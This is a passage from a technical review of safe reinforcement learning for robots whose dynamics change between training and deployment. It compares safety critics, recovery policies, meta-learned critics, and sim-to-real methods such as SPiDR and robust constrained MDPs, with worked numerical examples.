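Srinivasan and colleagues call their method SQRL, for safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning. The agent pretrains on an easier task where failure is acceptable, then fine-tunes on a harder one where it isn't. In both phases it samples several candidate actions, discards those whose estimated probability of failure is above the threshold, and picks from the rest. If none is left, it takes the action with the lowest estimate. During pretraining it prefers actions just below the threshold, because their outcomes are the most informative about the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

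In fine-tuning, the agent starts from the pretrained policy and continues to filter its actions. A penalty in the training objective discourages the policy from proposing actions that the filter would remove. The published procedure updates the policy in this phase but not the critic. Engineers also choose the discount and threshold during pretraining, because testing different values in the target environment would be unsafe. These settings therefore suit how quickly danger develops in the source environment.

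The critic's value depends on what the agent does after the proposed action, so it matters which policy generates the training data. Early in pretraining, the agent acts almost at random. If a robot takes one careful step and then moves at random until it falls, the careful step looks dangerous in the recording. A critic trained on all such recordings would overestimate the danger for an agent that keeps acting carefully. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on episodes in which it has already filtered the agent's actions.

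Unlike the theory, their implementation draws the next action $a'$ from the unfiltered policy when it calculates the right-hand side of the equation. A new critic predicts failure for most actions, so filtering with it would reject many safe actions that the agent needs to try. The critic in the experiments is therefore a compromise between a critic for the filtered policy and one for the unfiltered policy.

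### What the safety theorem assumes

The SQRL theorem states that every policy the agent tries during fine-tuning keeps its discounted probability of failure within the threshold $\epsilon$. Srinivasan and colleagues need four assumptions for this proof, which they say do not apply to their experiments. A change in dynamics can break all four:

| Assumption | How changed dynamics can break it |
|---|---|
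| The critic is exact for every state and action the agent has experienced. | The drifting car's value is exact in the source (0.17) and wrong in the target (0.49). |
| The probability of moving into a failure state is either zero or above $\epsilon$. | A new wind topples the robot in 2% of steps. |
| The pretraining data cover every state and action that occurs in fine-tuning. | A slippery floor takes the robot to speeds it never reached before. |
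| From every state that is not a failure, some action has a nonzero chance of leading to another such state. | Weaker brakes remove the last action that could have stopped the car. |

The first assumption fails even where the third holds. The agent may have tried the same action in the same place a thousand times, but the recorded outcomes come from the old dynamics.

Most of the proof depends on the second assumption. The critic estimates risk under the pretrained policy, but the agent follows new policies during fine-tuning. These could take a small permitted risk at every step until failure is almost certain, like the robot with the 4.7% chance of falling. The assumption rules this out by making every immediate risk either zero or large enough to block. Strictly, any nonzero risk would have to exceed $\epsilon/\gamma$, since the critic discounts even a failure in the next step. With SQRL's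 default threshold of 0.1 and discount of 0.7, that is about 14%.

The fourth assumption is unrealistic in a world without randomness, because it implies that the agent can always avoid failure. A car, for example, could never be too close to a wall to stop. In a random world, the assumption is too weak, because it holds even if every available action has a 99% chance of leading to failure at the next step. The filter would then reject every action, and the agent would take the least bad one.

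### Three tasks and one change in friction

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent with noisy movements has to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a longer detour. SQRL's fall rate during learning was only 1%. With a threshold of 0.05, the agent took the detour, and at 0.2 it crossed the bridge.

In the second task, a four-legged robot called Minitaur learned to run at 0.3 m/s and then had to run at 0.4 m/s. While learning the faster speed, the SQRL agent fell about 5% of the time, about a third as often as an agent without the critic. In the third task, a five-fingered robotic hand learned to give a cube a quarter turn and then had to turn it 50% farther. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but the agent without the critic rotated it better, because the critic had made the SQRL agent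 too cautious.

In all three, the task changes while the physics stays the same, so a critic can transfer well as long as the new policy resembles the old one. Only one fine-tuning test changed the dynamics, by raising the friction of Minitaur's feet by 25%. Srinivasan and colleagues take this test as evidence that SQRL works under changed dynamics, but the 5% fall rate comes from the faster-speed test instead. Higher friction is also probably easier to handle than lower friction, since the robot is less likely to slip. Srinivasan and colleagues also trained a SQRL agent with randomly varied foot friction and body masses, and suggest transfer to real robots as future work.

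### Recovery RL: a second policy for emergencies

SQRL trains one policy both to make progress and to stay safe. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses two policies. The task policy is trained only to maximize reward. When the critic's value for its proposed action exceeds the threshold, a recovery policy, trained only to lower the critic's value, acts instead. The task policy then learns as if its own proposed action had produced the result. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely succeeded, because it never learned what happened when it proposed a dangerous action.

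Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five other safe methods, including SQRL, in six simulated tasks. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to constraint violations was 2 to 20 times higher than that of the next best method. On a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it was three times higher. All the methods that used a critic started with the same data for training it, so the comparison is mainly between ways of responding to a warning.

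Most of the benefit depended on training the critic and the recovery policy before the agent began. Results fell sharply without this pretraining, but much less when they were pretrained and then stopped learning. In one task, extracting a block without toppling its neighbours, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for pretraining, although the main experiments used 20,000. When the agent violated a constraint, the recovery policy was usually already in control, which means the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to avert it.

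All of these recordings came from the environment where the agent would later be tested. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues started the agent in various places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. This is reasonable when a collision does little damage, but a planetary rover could hardly be trained this way.

### MESA: a critic that is easy to adapt

In *MESA*, Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues use recordings from many source environments with different dynamics, plus a much smaller set from the target. They assume that the failure set stays the same. The simplest approach would be to pool the source recordings, train one critic on all of them and then fine-tune it on the target data. MESA instead uses a method called model-agnostic meta-learning, which chooses the critic's starting weights $\psi$ to minimise

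$$\sum_i L_i\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L_i(\psi)\big).$$

$L_i$ is the critic's error on data from source $i$, and the expression in brackets is the weights after one training step on that data. Pooled training minimises the errors measured before this step, while meta-learning minimises the errors measured after it.

A toy example shows how meta-learning differs from pooled training. Suppose a critic has to learn only the stopping distance, which is 25 m for one source car and 50 m for another, and represents it as the product of two weights. Pooled training leads to the average, 37.5 m, but does not favor $6.12 \times 6.12$ over $22.3 \times 1.68$, since both give about that product. Meta-learning would choose the second pair because it adapts faster to new data. With squared error and a step size of 0.001, one step on data from the second car moves the first pair's product to only 39.4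 m but the second pair's to 50 m, because a small change in the weight of 1.68 has a large effect when the other weight is 22.3.

The agent next adapts the critic to the target recordings and trains a recovery policy on them. It then learns its task as in Recovery RL, while continuing to update the critic and the recovery policy. Adaptation is quick. Meta-learning prepares the critic for a single training step, though the experiments used 100 in the navigation tasks and 500 in the others.

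Luo and colleagues expect the critic to be too pessimistic at first, which is the safer error. They attribute this to source data that consist largely of violations, but violations make up between 3.5% and 28% of the steps. A more likely reason is that the data come from random or half-trained policies, which often fail soon after a harmless action. Srinivasan and colleagues tried to avoid the same pessimism.

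### Five domains

Luo and colleagues tested MESA in five simulated domains, with five random seeds each. In two navigation tasks, the agent must avoid walls while the effect of its commands on its movements varies. The pole and half-cheetah tasks are adapted from CARL's tests. In the fifth, Ant also has to run with a disabled joint, without hitting the ground with its torso.

| Domain | Source datasets | Steps in each | Violations in each | Target steps | Target violations |
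|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 20 to 25 | 10,000 | 680 | about 100 | 15 |
| Navigation 2 | 20 to 25 | 10,000 | 1,200 | about 200 | 36 |
| Pole on a cart | 20 | about 20,000 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah | 4 | about 400,000 | 14,000 | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| Ant | 3 | about 400,000 | 113,000 | 40,000 | 11,200 |

MESA's advantage over pooled training was clearest for both legged robots, and Luo and colleagues report that it cut violations by up to about half. The gap was small in navigation. They suggest this is because the same places remain safe whatever the dynamics, so one pooled critic can serve for all of them. When different joints fail, the boundary of safe behaviour moves much more, and a pooled critic has to average over boundaries that don't match.

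On the pole task, MESA did about as well as the other methods. This task was also the clearest test outside the training range, since the source poles were 0.4 to 0.8 long and the target pole was 1. The result gives little reason to think that meta-learning helps a critic extrapolate.

CARL and a version of it restricted to recorded source data did better than MESA and all the other methods in Navigation 1, but made little progress in Navigation 2. With the legged robots, they mostly satisfied the constraint, but only because they hardly moved. Luo and colleagues blame CARL's planner for this. The half-cheetah did run in CARL's original tests, so CARL's failure here may partly reflect the new set-up. MESA also started with thousands of labelled violations from the target, whereas the restricted version of CARL, as Luo and colleagues describe it, received only source recordings.

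In another half-cheetah test, Luo and colleagues trained on joints with no power and tested on joints that kept 50% to 95% of their power. MESA caused fewer violations and earned more reward than pooled training. Each joint's power in the targets lay between values that occurred in the sources, where it was zero in one dataset and full in the others, although the paper describes the targets as outside the training distribution. A weak joint is also a milder fault than a dead one. A target with two dead joints would have been a harder test.

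### Violations before the count begins

The main objection to MESA is that the half-cheetah's adaptation data already contained 2,400 violations in the target environment. The reported reduction includes only later violations. If an agent had to collect this data itself, it would have to fail repeatedly to learn to avoid failure, which is the problem transfer should solve. The comparison with pooled training is still fair, since both methods used the same target data, but it doesn't show that MESA lowers the total number of failures.

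The figure of 2,400 overstates the number of separate accidents because episodes continued after a violation. A robot that lay with its head on the floor for sixty steps added sixty to the count. The dataset's forty episodes, each 1,000 steps long, averaged sixty violating steps. A real robot that breaks when it falls could not have provided such data.

Luo and colleagues found that, using MESA, the half-cheetah did almost as well with a quarter of the data (ten episodes) as with all of it, but clearly worse with an eighth or a sixteenth. If violations were spread evenly, the quarter-sized dataset still contained about 600 of them.

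They respond to the objection by saying that accident logs from earlier deployments may already exist, in which case the agent adds no new harm by learning from them. This is plausible for a fleet, where dozens of robots of one model may have fallen after the same motor wore out. The logs would need to record actions and sensor readings in the seconds before each fall, and to come from machines with the same fault as the target. No such logs exist for the first robot of its kind, or the first fault of its kind.

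A competent robot's log would also differ from the data in the experiments. It would contain long stretches of normal walking and a few falls, whereas Luo and colleagues collected their target data with a random policy, which tries many different actions near the point of failure. The ten episodes that were enough in the experiment may therefore not be enough in practice.

Deliberate crashes can be worthwhile if many machines share the result. Suppose engineers let one robot fall 200 times on a padded floor, and the resulting critic prevents 50 falls by each other robot in the fleet. The total number of falls is lower if more than four other robots use the critic. The padding reduces the damage further, provided it doesn't change how the robot falls.

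### Critics and dynamics models compared

A critic is much faster to use than a dynamics model, but it needs more specific training data. A dynamics model learns from every recorded step, including uneventful ones, while a critic needs recordings that lead to failure and involve the kinds of actions it will later evaluate. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a common mismatch between the actions in the training data and those the task policy will propose. If engineers train the critic on the behaviour of a purely cautious policy, such as a robot that never grasps a bag, it learns little about what happens when the task policy has the robot drag the bag across a table.

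On the other hand, a critic trained directly on recordings avoids the errors of a learned model. *V-OCBF* (2025) compared two safety functions for a simulated vehicle over 500 episodes. The one trained directly on recorded data kept the vehicle safe in 98.3% of episodes. The one trained with a learned dynamics model kept it safe in 94.6%, failing about three times as often, and earned less reward. The paper attributes the difference to the model's unreliable predictions for actions absent from the data. Using the learned model only at the end, to choose an action that satisfied the safety function, did almost no harm. The test used a single environment, so it shows the effect of an imperfect model but not of changed dynamics.

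A critic's discount limits how far ahead it can detect danger. With SQRL's default discount of 0.7 and its other default settings, the agent blocks an action that leads to certain failure only if the failure comes within six steps. CARL looks 25 steps ahead. Raising SQRL's discount to 0.95 would extend the critic's range to 44 steps, but it would also let more error build up, because each value depends on the estimate for the next step. If every update adds an error of 0.01, the total can reach 0.03 with a discount of 0.7 and 0.2 with a discount of 0.95.

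The largest difference is that the agent can correct a dynamics model more easily than a critic. Correcting one number in the model, such as the braking rate, updates every danger estimate without the agent having to experience a failure, whereas a critic has no such number.

It can still learn something from a safe step. The drifting car, for example, has just moved from 2.5 m to 1.25 m from the ditch, where the old critic's value is 0.34. By the recursive equation, the value at 2.5 m should therefore be $0.7 \times 0.34 = 0.24$ instead of 0.17, which is enough to cross the threshold next time. But the true value is 0.49. The correction is too small because the value at 1.25 m is also out of date, and the agent would have to go closer to the ditch to correct it.

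Engineers can combine the critic with a learned dynamics model. Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two recovery policies, one that learned to lower the critic's value and one that planned with a learned dynamics model and used the critic to score the plans. The planning policy did much better in the tasks with blocks. They suggest that planning can partly make up for the critic's errors, but they did not test this explanation separately.

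### Tests under changed dynamics since 2025

A slightly outdated safety function can still be useful. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested a learned safety filter on 16 new layouts at 4 m/s. The filter assumed a friction coefficient of 1.0. When the coefficient was actually 0.85, the planner alone was unsafe on three layouts and the filtered system on none. At 0.70, the planner alone was unsafe on seven and the filtered system on one. The filtered system also reached its goal more often, on 11 layouts instead of 6 at 0.70. With so few layouts, even the larger safety difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.07$).

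The low speed probably helped. If friction limits braking, a vehicle at 4 m/s needs about 0.8 m to stop at a friction coefficient of 1.0 and 1.2 m at 0.70, a difference that a modest safety margin can cover. At 20 m/s, the same drop in friction would add almost 9 m, which is too much for such a margin.

*When World Models Lie* shows how a larger change can go unnoticed. It trains a world model on 1,500 recorded drives of a simple simulated car, then trains a value function on the world model's predictions. It then adds a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. In its example, cars with any of three existing kinds of filter, or with none, all hit an obstacle. One filter relies on disagreement within an ensemble, which stays low even inside the zone.

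Another filter checked whether the value function satisfied its own recursive equation. The drifting car shows how this check can fail. Under the old dynamics, the next value would be 0.24, and $0.7 \times 0.24$ is about 0.17, which is what the critic returned. The critic's value therefore passes the check even though it is wrong. The paper's own filter, which checks predictions against observations, steered its car away in time.

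A risk estimate can be less accurate if a false alarm does little harm. In *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to fit a wrench onto a nut, and a network to predict whether the attempt will succeed before time runs out. Both learned only in simulation. When the predicted chance of success is too low, the robot lifts the wrench and tries again, so a false alarm only causes an unnecessary retry. The paper compares this with a simpler version that decides when to retry from the elapsed time alone.

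On the real robot, with 50 trials for each of three nut sizes, the policy failed 11 times in 150 without retries, five times with the timer, and twice with the learned predictor. The predictor also triggered fewer retries than the timer in successful trials. For the middle size, it triggered them in 14% of those trials, compared with 27% for the timer. The predictor evidently transferred to real friction and sensors. But the timer alone removed more than half of the failures, so much of the benefit came from being able to retry, which a robot can't do after an irreversible failure such as falling off a ledge.

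The newest methods try to give the critic the information it lacks. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026), the critic receives a summary of the agent's recent experience as an extra input, so its estimate can change as the agent observes the target environment, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this kind of adaptation with earlier methods, such as MESA, that have to update their weights.

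The critic in Kwon and colleagues' method predicts future cost, and the agent compares the highest prediction in an ensemble with its remaining budget. An action that fits the budget keeps its usual probability. One that would exceed it by 2 has its weight multiplied by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, so the agent is less likely to choose it but still can. They tested the method on five benchmarks with targets outside the training distribution. After a short period of experience, it earned more reward than a strong alternative on four of them, and its average cost was equal or lower on all five. It mostly stayed within the budget, except when the budget was close to zero, the case that matters most when a single failure is unacceptable.

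Kwon and colleagues also prove a bound that accounts for errors, whereas the SQRL theorem assumes there are none. At each step, the margin between the remaining budget and the predicted cost can shrink by at most the critic's inconsistency plus a term proportional to the error in predicting the next state. If these add up to 0.05 per step, a margin of 1 could disappear in twenty steps. The bound depends on the size of both errors in the target environment, which the agent cannot measure before it gets there.

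## Allowing for the simulator's errors

A designer can add a safety margin during training to allow for errors in the simulators, even without knowing exactly how large those errors are. Too small a margin leads to accidents, and too large a margin leads to a robot that barely moves. The usual starting point, a limit on the average amount of unsafe behavior across many simulators, includes no margin.

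### When the average looks safe

Suppose a policy crashes in 0, 0, 0, 0 and 50% of episodes in five simulators. On average it meets a 10% limit, even though the target may resemble the fifth simulator. Ordinary domain randomization with a safety constraint permits this, because it solves

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu} J_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu} C_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi) \le d.$$

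Here $\xi$ stands for a simulator's parameters, such as tyre friction, $\mu$ is the distribution the designer draws them from, and $\hat p_\xi$ is the simulated dynamics with those parameters.

The average is the right figure for the operator of a thousand vehicles that vary in the same way as the simulators, but it is wrong for any single vehicle. About one trip in ten across the fleet would end in a crash, and 200 of the vehicles would have all the crashes.

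Training can easily produce such lopsided results. If driving faster earns more reward in every simulator, the training algorithm will raise the speed until the average crash rate reaches the limit. Since four of the simulators have no crashes, all the crashes that the limit allows can then happen in the fifth.

### A counterexample with identical simulators

As and colleagues construct an example in which even a tiny error in the simulators breaks the constraint. The agent makes a single choice between two actions, then stays forever in one of two states. In the "work" state, it earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every step. In the "rest" state, it gets neither. The chance of ending up in the work state is higher in reality than in the simulators by a small amount $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$, reaching the work state incurs a total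 cost of $0.99/0.01 = 99$, which gives these figures:

| | Chance of work, simulated | Chance of work, real | Expected cost, simulated | Expected cost, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 50.49 | 51.48 |
| Action 2 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 49.50 | 50.49 |

The budget is 50.49. Both actions satisfy it in simulation, so the agent picks action 1, which brings more reward. In reality, action 1 exceeds the budget by 2%, and only action 2 is safe. The same happens for any positive $\varepsilon$ up to 0.25, and at 0.25 the excess reaches a third of the budget.

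All the simulators in this example are identical, so the unsafe action does not result from averaging over them. A designer who required the policy to satisfy the constraint in the worst simulator would get the same action. The example relies on a budget that exactly equals the simulated cost of action 1, but training often produces this situation, because an agent that can get more reward by taking more risk will use up its budget in simulation. If the simulator underestimates the cost at all, the agent will then violate the constraint.

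### A bound on the real cost

SPiDR, which stands for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization", starts from a bound on how large the underestimate can be. As and colleagues prove that

$$C_{p^\star}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu} C_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\, \bar D(\pi).$$

On the left is the policy's expected cost under the real dynamics $p^\star$. The first term on the right is its average cost in simulation, and the second allows for the difference in dynamics:

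- $\bar D(\pi)$ is the average gap between the simulated and real dynamics. For a single state and action, the gap is the Wasserstein distance $D_W(\hat p_\xi, p^\star)(s,a)$ between the simulated and real next states. If both are deterministic, it is simply how far apart they are. The average covers all the simulators and weights each state and action by the share of discounted time that the policy spends there in simulation. These shares add up to 1.
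- $L_C$ limits how much the expected future cost in the real environment can change when the state changes by one unit.
- The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ adds up the effects of errors over all later steps.

Suppose a car has a simulated cost of 4, a budget of 5 and a discount of 0.9. Moving the car by one metre changes its expected future cost by at most 2, and the simulated and real next positions differ by 0.05 m on average. The second term is then $(0.9 \times 2 / 0.1) \times 0.05 = 0.9$, so the real cost is at most 4.9 and the policy is safe. If the average gap is 0.1 m, the bound rises to 5.8, which is over budget, so it no longer proves that the policy is safe, although the policy may still be.

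The bound is least useful where failure is abrupt. Suppose one car clips an obstacle at a cost of 10, and another car one centimetre to the side misses it. $L_C$ is then at least 1,000 per metre, and a gap of 0.05 m adds 450 to the bound.

### The extra factor in the penalty

To make the agent satisfy the bound, As and colleagues add a penalty to the cost of every step and then train with an ordinary constrained algorithm:

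$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma} \max_{\xi} D_W(\hat p_\xi, p^\star)(s,a).$$

They use the largest gap over all simulators because they cannot tell how large each simulator's gap is. But the formula also counts the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ twice. In the bound, this factor multiplies an average whose weights add up to 1. The training algorithm adds up the penalised cost over all steps with weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \ldots$, which add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. This sum already includes the factor, so the penalty that matches the bound is $\gamma L_C \max_\xi D_W$.

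For the car with a gap of 0.05 m in every state and simulator, the matching penalty is 0.09 per step, which adds up to 0.9. The published formula gives 0.9 per step, which adds up to 9 and raises the total to 13.

The mistake makes the penalty larger, which can only make the agent more cautious but can leave it with no permitted policy. In the counterexample, $L_C$ is 100 and the gap is 0.01 for both actions. The matching penalty adds 0.99 to each action's simulated cost. This gives exactly the real costs in the table, so the agent chooses action 2. The published formula adds 99, so even action 2, the only safe one, comes to 148.5 and is ruled out. The mistake does not affect the experiments, because As and colleagues replace the whole constant with a tuned weight.

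### Disagreement as a substitute for the gap

Calculating the penalty requires data from the real system, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators instead. At each training step, $n$ simulators with randomly drawn parameters each predict the next state from the same state and action. SPiDR sums the variance of these predictions over the components of the state to get $v(s,a)$. The agent then trains with the cost $c(s,a) + \lambda v(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. CARL also uses disagreement, but within an ensemble of learned networks. These networks can converge on the same prediction, whereas SPiDR's simulators continue to differ as long as their parameters do.

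For example, suppose three simulated cars brake at 4, 6 and 8 m/s². After 0.1 seconds of full braking, their speeds have fallen by 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 m/s, a variance of 0.027. Halving the braking force halves the differences and quarters the variance, to about 0.007. Braking half as hard for twice as long therefore halves the total penalty, which encourages the agent to brake early and gently. While the cars coast, the simulators predict the same speed, so there is no penalty.

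As and colleagues measured this pattern in a task where an agent swings up a pole on a moving cart. Disagreement generally grew with the size of the action. For any nonzero action, it was highest near the upright position, where a small push determines which way the pole falls.

The variance is not a direct measure of the gap, though. Doubling the spread of the simulators' predictions quadruples the variance, and recording positions in centimetres instead of metres multiplies it by 10,000. The variance also includes ordinary randomness, because each prediction is a random draw. In the counterexample, the identical simulators still produce a variance of about 0.25 because chance decides where the agent ends up. That variance is slightly larger for the safe action than for the unsafe one.

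### What the safety theorem assumes

Under the theorem, a policy that stays within the budget with the penalised cost will also stay within it in the real environment. This requires that such a policy exists, that the expected future cost changes smoothly with the state, and that the gap is finite. Above all, the penalty must be at least as large as the true gap requires.

To show that $\lambda v$ can be large enough, As and colleagues add three more assumptions. The state space is bounded. The simulators' predictions differ by at least a minimum amount everywhere. And the real dynamics are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the average simulator, as is every simulator. This distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how surprising real outcomes would be to someone who believed the simulator. With high probability, the gap is then at most

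$$k_1 v(s,a) + k_2\, \varepsilon + r(n),$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants and $r(n)$ shrinks towards zero as the number of simulators grows. The second term covers errors that all the simulators share. Suppose a designer varies the friction in every simulator, but none of them models how a battery's voltage drops under load. They will all overestimate the motors' strength in the same way, and $v$ will contain no trace of it. More simulators shrink the last term but not $\varepsilon$. The designer could make $\lambda$ large enough to cover the shared error, because $v$ never falls below a minimum, but would first have to know how large the error is. The theorem therefore assumes a limit on the missing effect and cannot tell the designer whether the limit holds.

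The limit also has to be very tight to be useful. If every simulator predicts the same position with a random spread of 1 cm, and the real car ends up on average 1 cm to the side with the same spread, then $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. From the constants in the proof, this adds at least 6.7 m to the bound in an arena 10 m across. If the simulators are deterministic and never produce the real outcome, $\varepsilon$ is infinite and the theorem gives no useful bound. The third term is also too large. With eight simulators, which were enough in the experiments, it exceeds the width of the arena, and no gap can be larger than that width. Because the bound is so loose, the case for SPiDR depends on its experiments.

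### Six simulated tasks

In six simulated tasks, As and colleagues tested agents under changes that the agents had not met in training:

| Task | What the agent must avoid | Varied in training | Changed only in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | cart too far along its rail | motor strength | pole length |
| Four-legged running | extreme joint positions | strength of two kinds of motor | torso density, friction, strength of a third kind of motor |
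| Humanoid walking | extreme joint positions | hip motor strength | friction, knee motor strength |
| Two-legged walking | high joint speeds | motor strength | torso length |
| Navigating to a goal | hazard zones and collisions | motor strength | damping, mass |
| Racing a small car | obstacles and the arena's edge | throttle response | tyre forces, detailed motor behaviour |

As and colleagues compared SPiDR with three alternatives, using five training runs for each: an agent trained in a single simulator, ordinary domain randomization, and RAMU, a method that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. SPiDR kept its average cost within the budget on all six tasks, while the single-simulator agent and domain randomization did not. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on the first four tasks. They report most costs and rewards as plots, in which SPiDR loses little reward.

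The race car is the most informative test because its training simulators leave out the forces between the tyres and the ground, which the test simulator calculates. SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the budget. Widening the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make domain randomization safe. SPiDR probably succeeded because the training simulators disagree most when the car moves fast or changes speed sharply, which is also when tyre forces matter most, so the penalty discourages such driving even though none of these simulators includes tyre forces. The penalty would not protect against a missing effect that acts where the simulators agree, such as a side wind on a slow car.

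As and colleagues also checked whether the penalty was at least as large as the actual underestimate. On all six tasks, the average of $\lambda v$ was larger than the difference between the cost in training and in the test, though only just for the humanoid.

The number of simulators matters little beyond a small minimum. As and colleagues tried values of $n$ from 1 to 128 on three of the walking and running tasks. With eight or more simulators, the agent stayed within the budget on all three tasks, and its reward barely changed as $n$ increased. With a single simulator, the variance is zero and SPiDR reduces to domain randomization. With up to 32 simulators, training took only slightly longer than without the penalty. In a version of the pole task where the agent sees only camera images, training took 33 minutes instead of 30.

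The weight $\lambda$ matters more. In a pole-balancing task, As and colleagues tried nine weights from 0 to 0.95 with several ranges of motor strength. At 0.6, the agent satisfied the constraint for every range but lost an amount of reward that depended on the range.

### A race car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues then tested SPiDR on two real machines, with all training in simulation. The first was a remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena. They measured the severity of each collision by the car's kinetic energy, so faster collisions counted for more. They tested each policy in five trials and tracked the car with a motion-capture system.

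The policies trained with SPiDR stayed within the budget on average. Those trained with domain randomization exceeded it by a wide margin, although they had stayed within it in simulation. The more cautious SPiDR policies also earned more reward, because the others drove too fast and often overshot the goal.

A simpler precaution is to train with a smaller budget than the real one. On the car, As and colleagues tried training budgets of 7.5 and 0. Both reduced the real cost, but not enough to meet the real budget. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that satisfied the constraint even in simulation. A smaller budget also adds the same caution everywhere, whereas SPiDR adds more where the simulators disagree.

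The second machine was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow changing commands for speed and direction. It incurred a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where its legs could hit each other. As and colleagues ran ten trials of each policy, using the same sequences of commands for every policy. SPiDR satisfied the constraint but domain randomization did not, and the result was the same when they replaced the learning algorithm with PPO, another common one.

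The two methods lost about the same amount of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot. An engineer who looked only at how well the robot walked would have found nothing wrong with domain randomization. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) gives similar examples for robot arms, such as a robot that still puts objects in the right place after transfer but uses too much force.

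On the Go1, RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. The comparison puts RAMU at a disadvantage because it trained in a single simulator with default settings. As and colleagues suggest that it might transfer better if combined with domain randomization.

These results support SPiDR as a training method, but they are weaker evidence about any one policy. A robot that falls in a quarter of its trials still has about a 6% chance of completing ten without a fall. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) makes the related objection that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and not to the particular policy in the environment where it will operate.

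The choice of $\lambda$ also weakens the claim that SPiDR needs no real data. As and colleagues recommend choosing a range of weights that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then test the largest weight on the real machine and lower it until the real cost is close to the budget. On the car they compared weights of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65, and 45 was enough. If the first weight is large enough, the first deployment is safe and the later trials only improve performance. But choosing a large enough weight requires a good idea of how accurate the simulator is, and each reduction risks a violation.

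### Planning for the worst case

Instead of adding a penalty, a designer can require the agent to satisfy the constraint under every model in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J_p(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} C_p(\pi) \le d.$$

The policy that crashes in half its episodes in the fifth simulator would fail a 10% limit under this rule. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020) proposed combining constrained and worst-case decision problems in this way. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) added an algorithm and proved that it converges to a policy that satisfies the constraints.

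Planning for the worst case often makes an agent too cautious, partly because of a simplifying assumption called rectangularity. Under this assumption, according to *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020), the worst dynamics can be chosen separately for every state and action. Suppose a car has one worn tyre, on the left or on the right, and a 10% chance of crashing in any turn that puts weight on it. On a route with one left turn and one right turn, the risk is 10% whichever tyre is worn. But under rectangularity, the worn tyre can switch sides between the turns, so the calculated risk is $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$. An agent with a 10% risk limit would reject the route, even though the actual risk is within the limit whichever tyre is worn.

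The shape of the uncertainty set can have an even larger effect. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* analyses a set called $\delta$-contamination, which allows the dynamics to be arbitrarily wrong with probability $\delta$ at each step. If $\delta$ is 1% and a crash is possible, the worst-case chance of a crash within 100 steps is 63% whatever the agent does. For any policy to meet a 10% limit on that chance, the designer would have to reduce $\delta$ to about 0.1%.

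Worst-case methods also take more work to train, because the agent needs to find the worst model as well as the best policy. The worst model for reward can also differ from the worst model for cost, according to As and colleagues. For example, ice might cause the most crashes, while deep sand slows the car the most. Many algorithms turn the constraint into an adjustable penalty, which gives the right answer only if the problem has a property called strong duality. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) offers a method that does not depend on strong duality.

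*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) criticises worst-case methods for overly conservative policies and lower performance. It proposes adjusting the level of risk after deployment, as the agent learns about its environment. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* instead makes the agent robust during training, in a controlled environment where violations are acceptable, and then aims to guarantee safety when the dynamics change. According to the paper, earlier guarantees required the safety-related dynamics to stay the same.

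These guarantees cover only the models in the uncertainty set. In the counterexample from As and colleagues, a set built from the simulators would contain only one model, which is wrong.

### Giving extra weight to bad models

Between the average and the worst case is RAMU, short for "risk-averse model uncertainty", which Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. It sorts several possible models by their predicted cost and gives the worse ones more weight. With five models, the $i$th worst gets the weight

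$$w_i = g\!\left(\tfrac{i}{5}\right) - g\!\left(\tfrac{i-1}{5}\right), \qquad g(u) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(u) + \eta\big),$$

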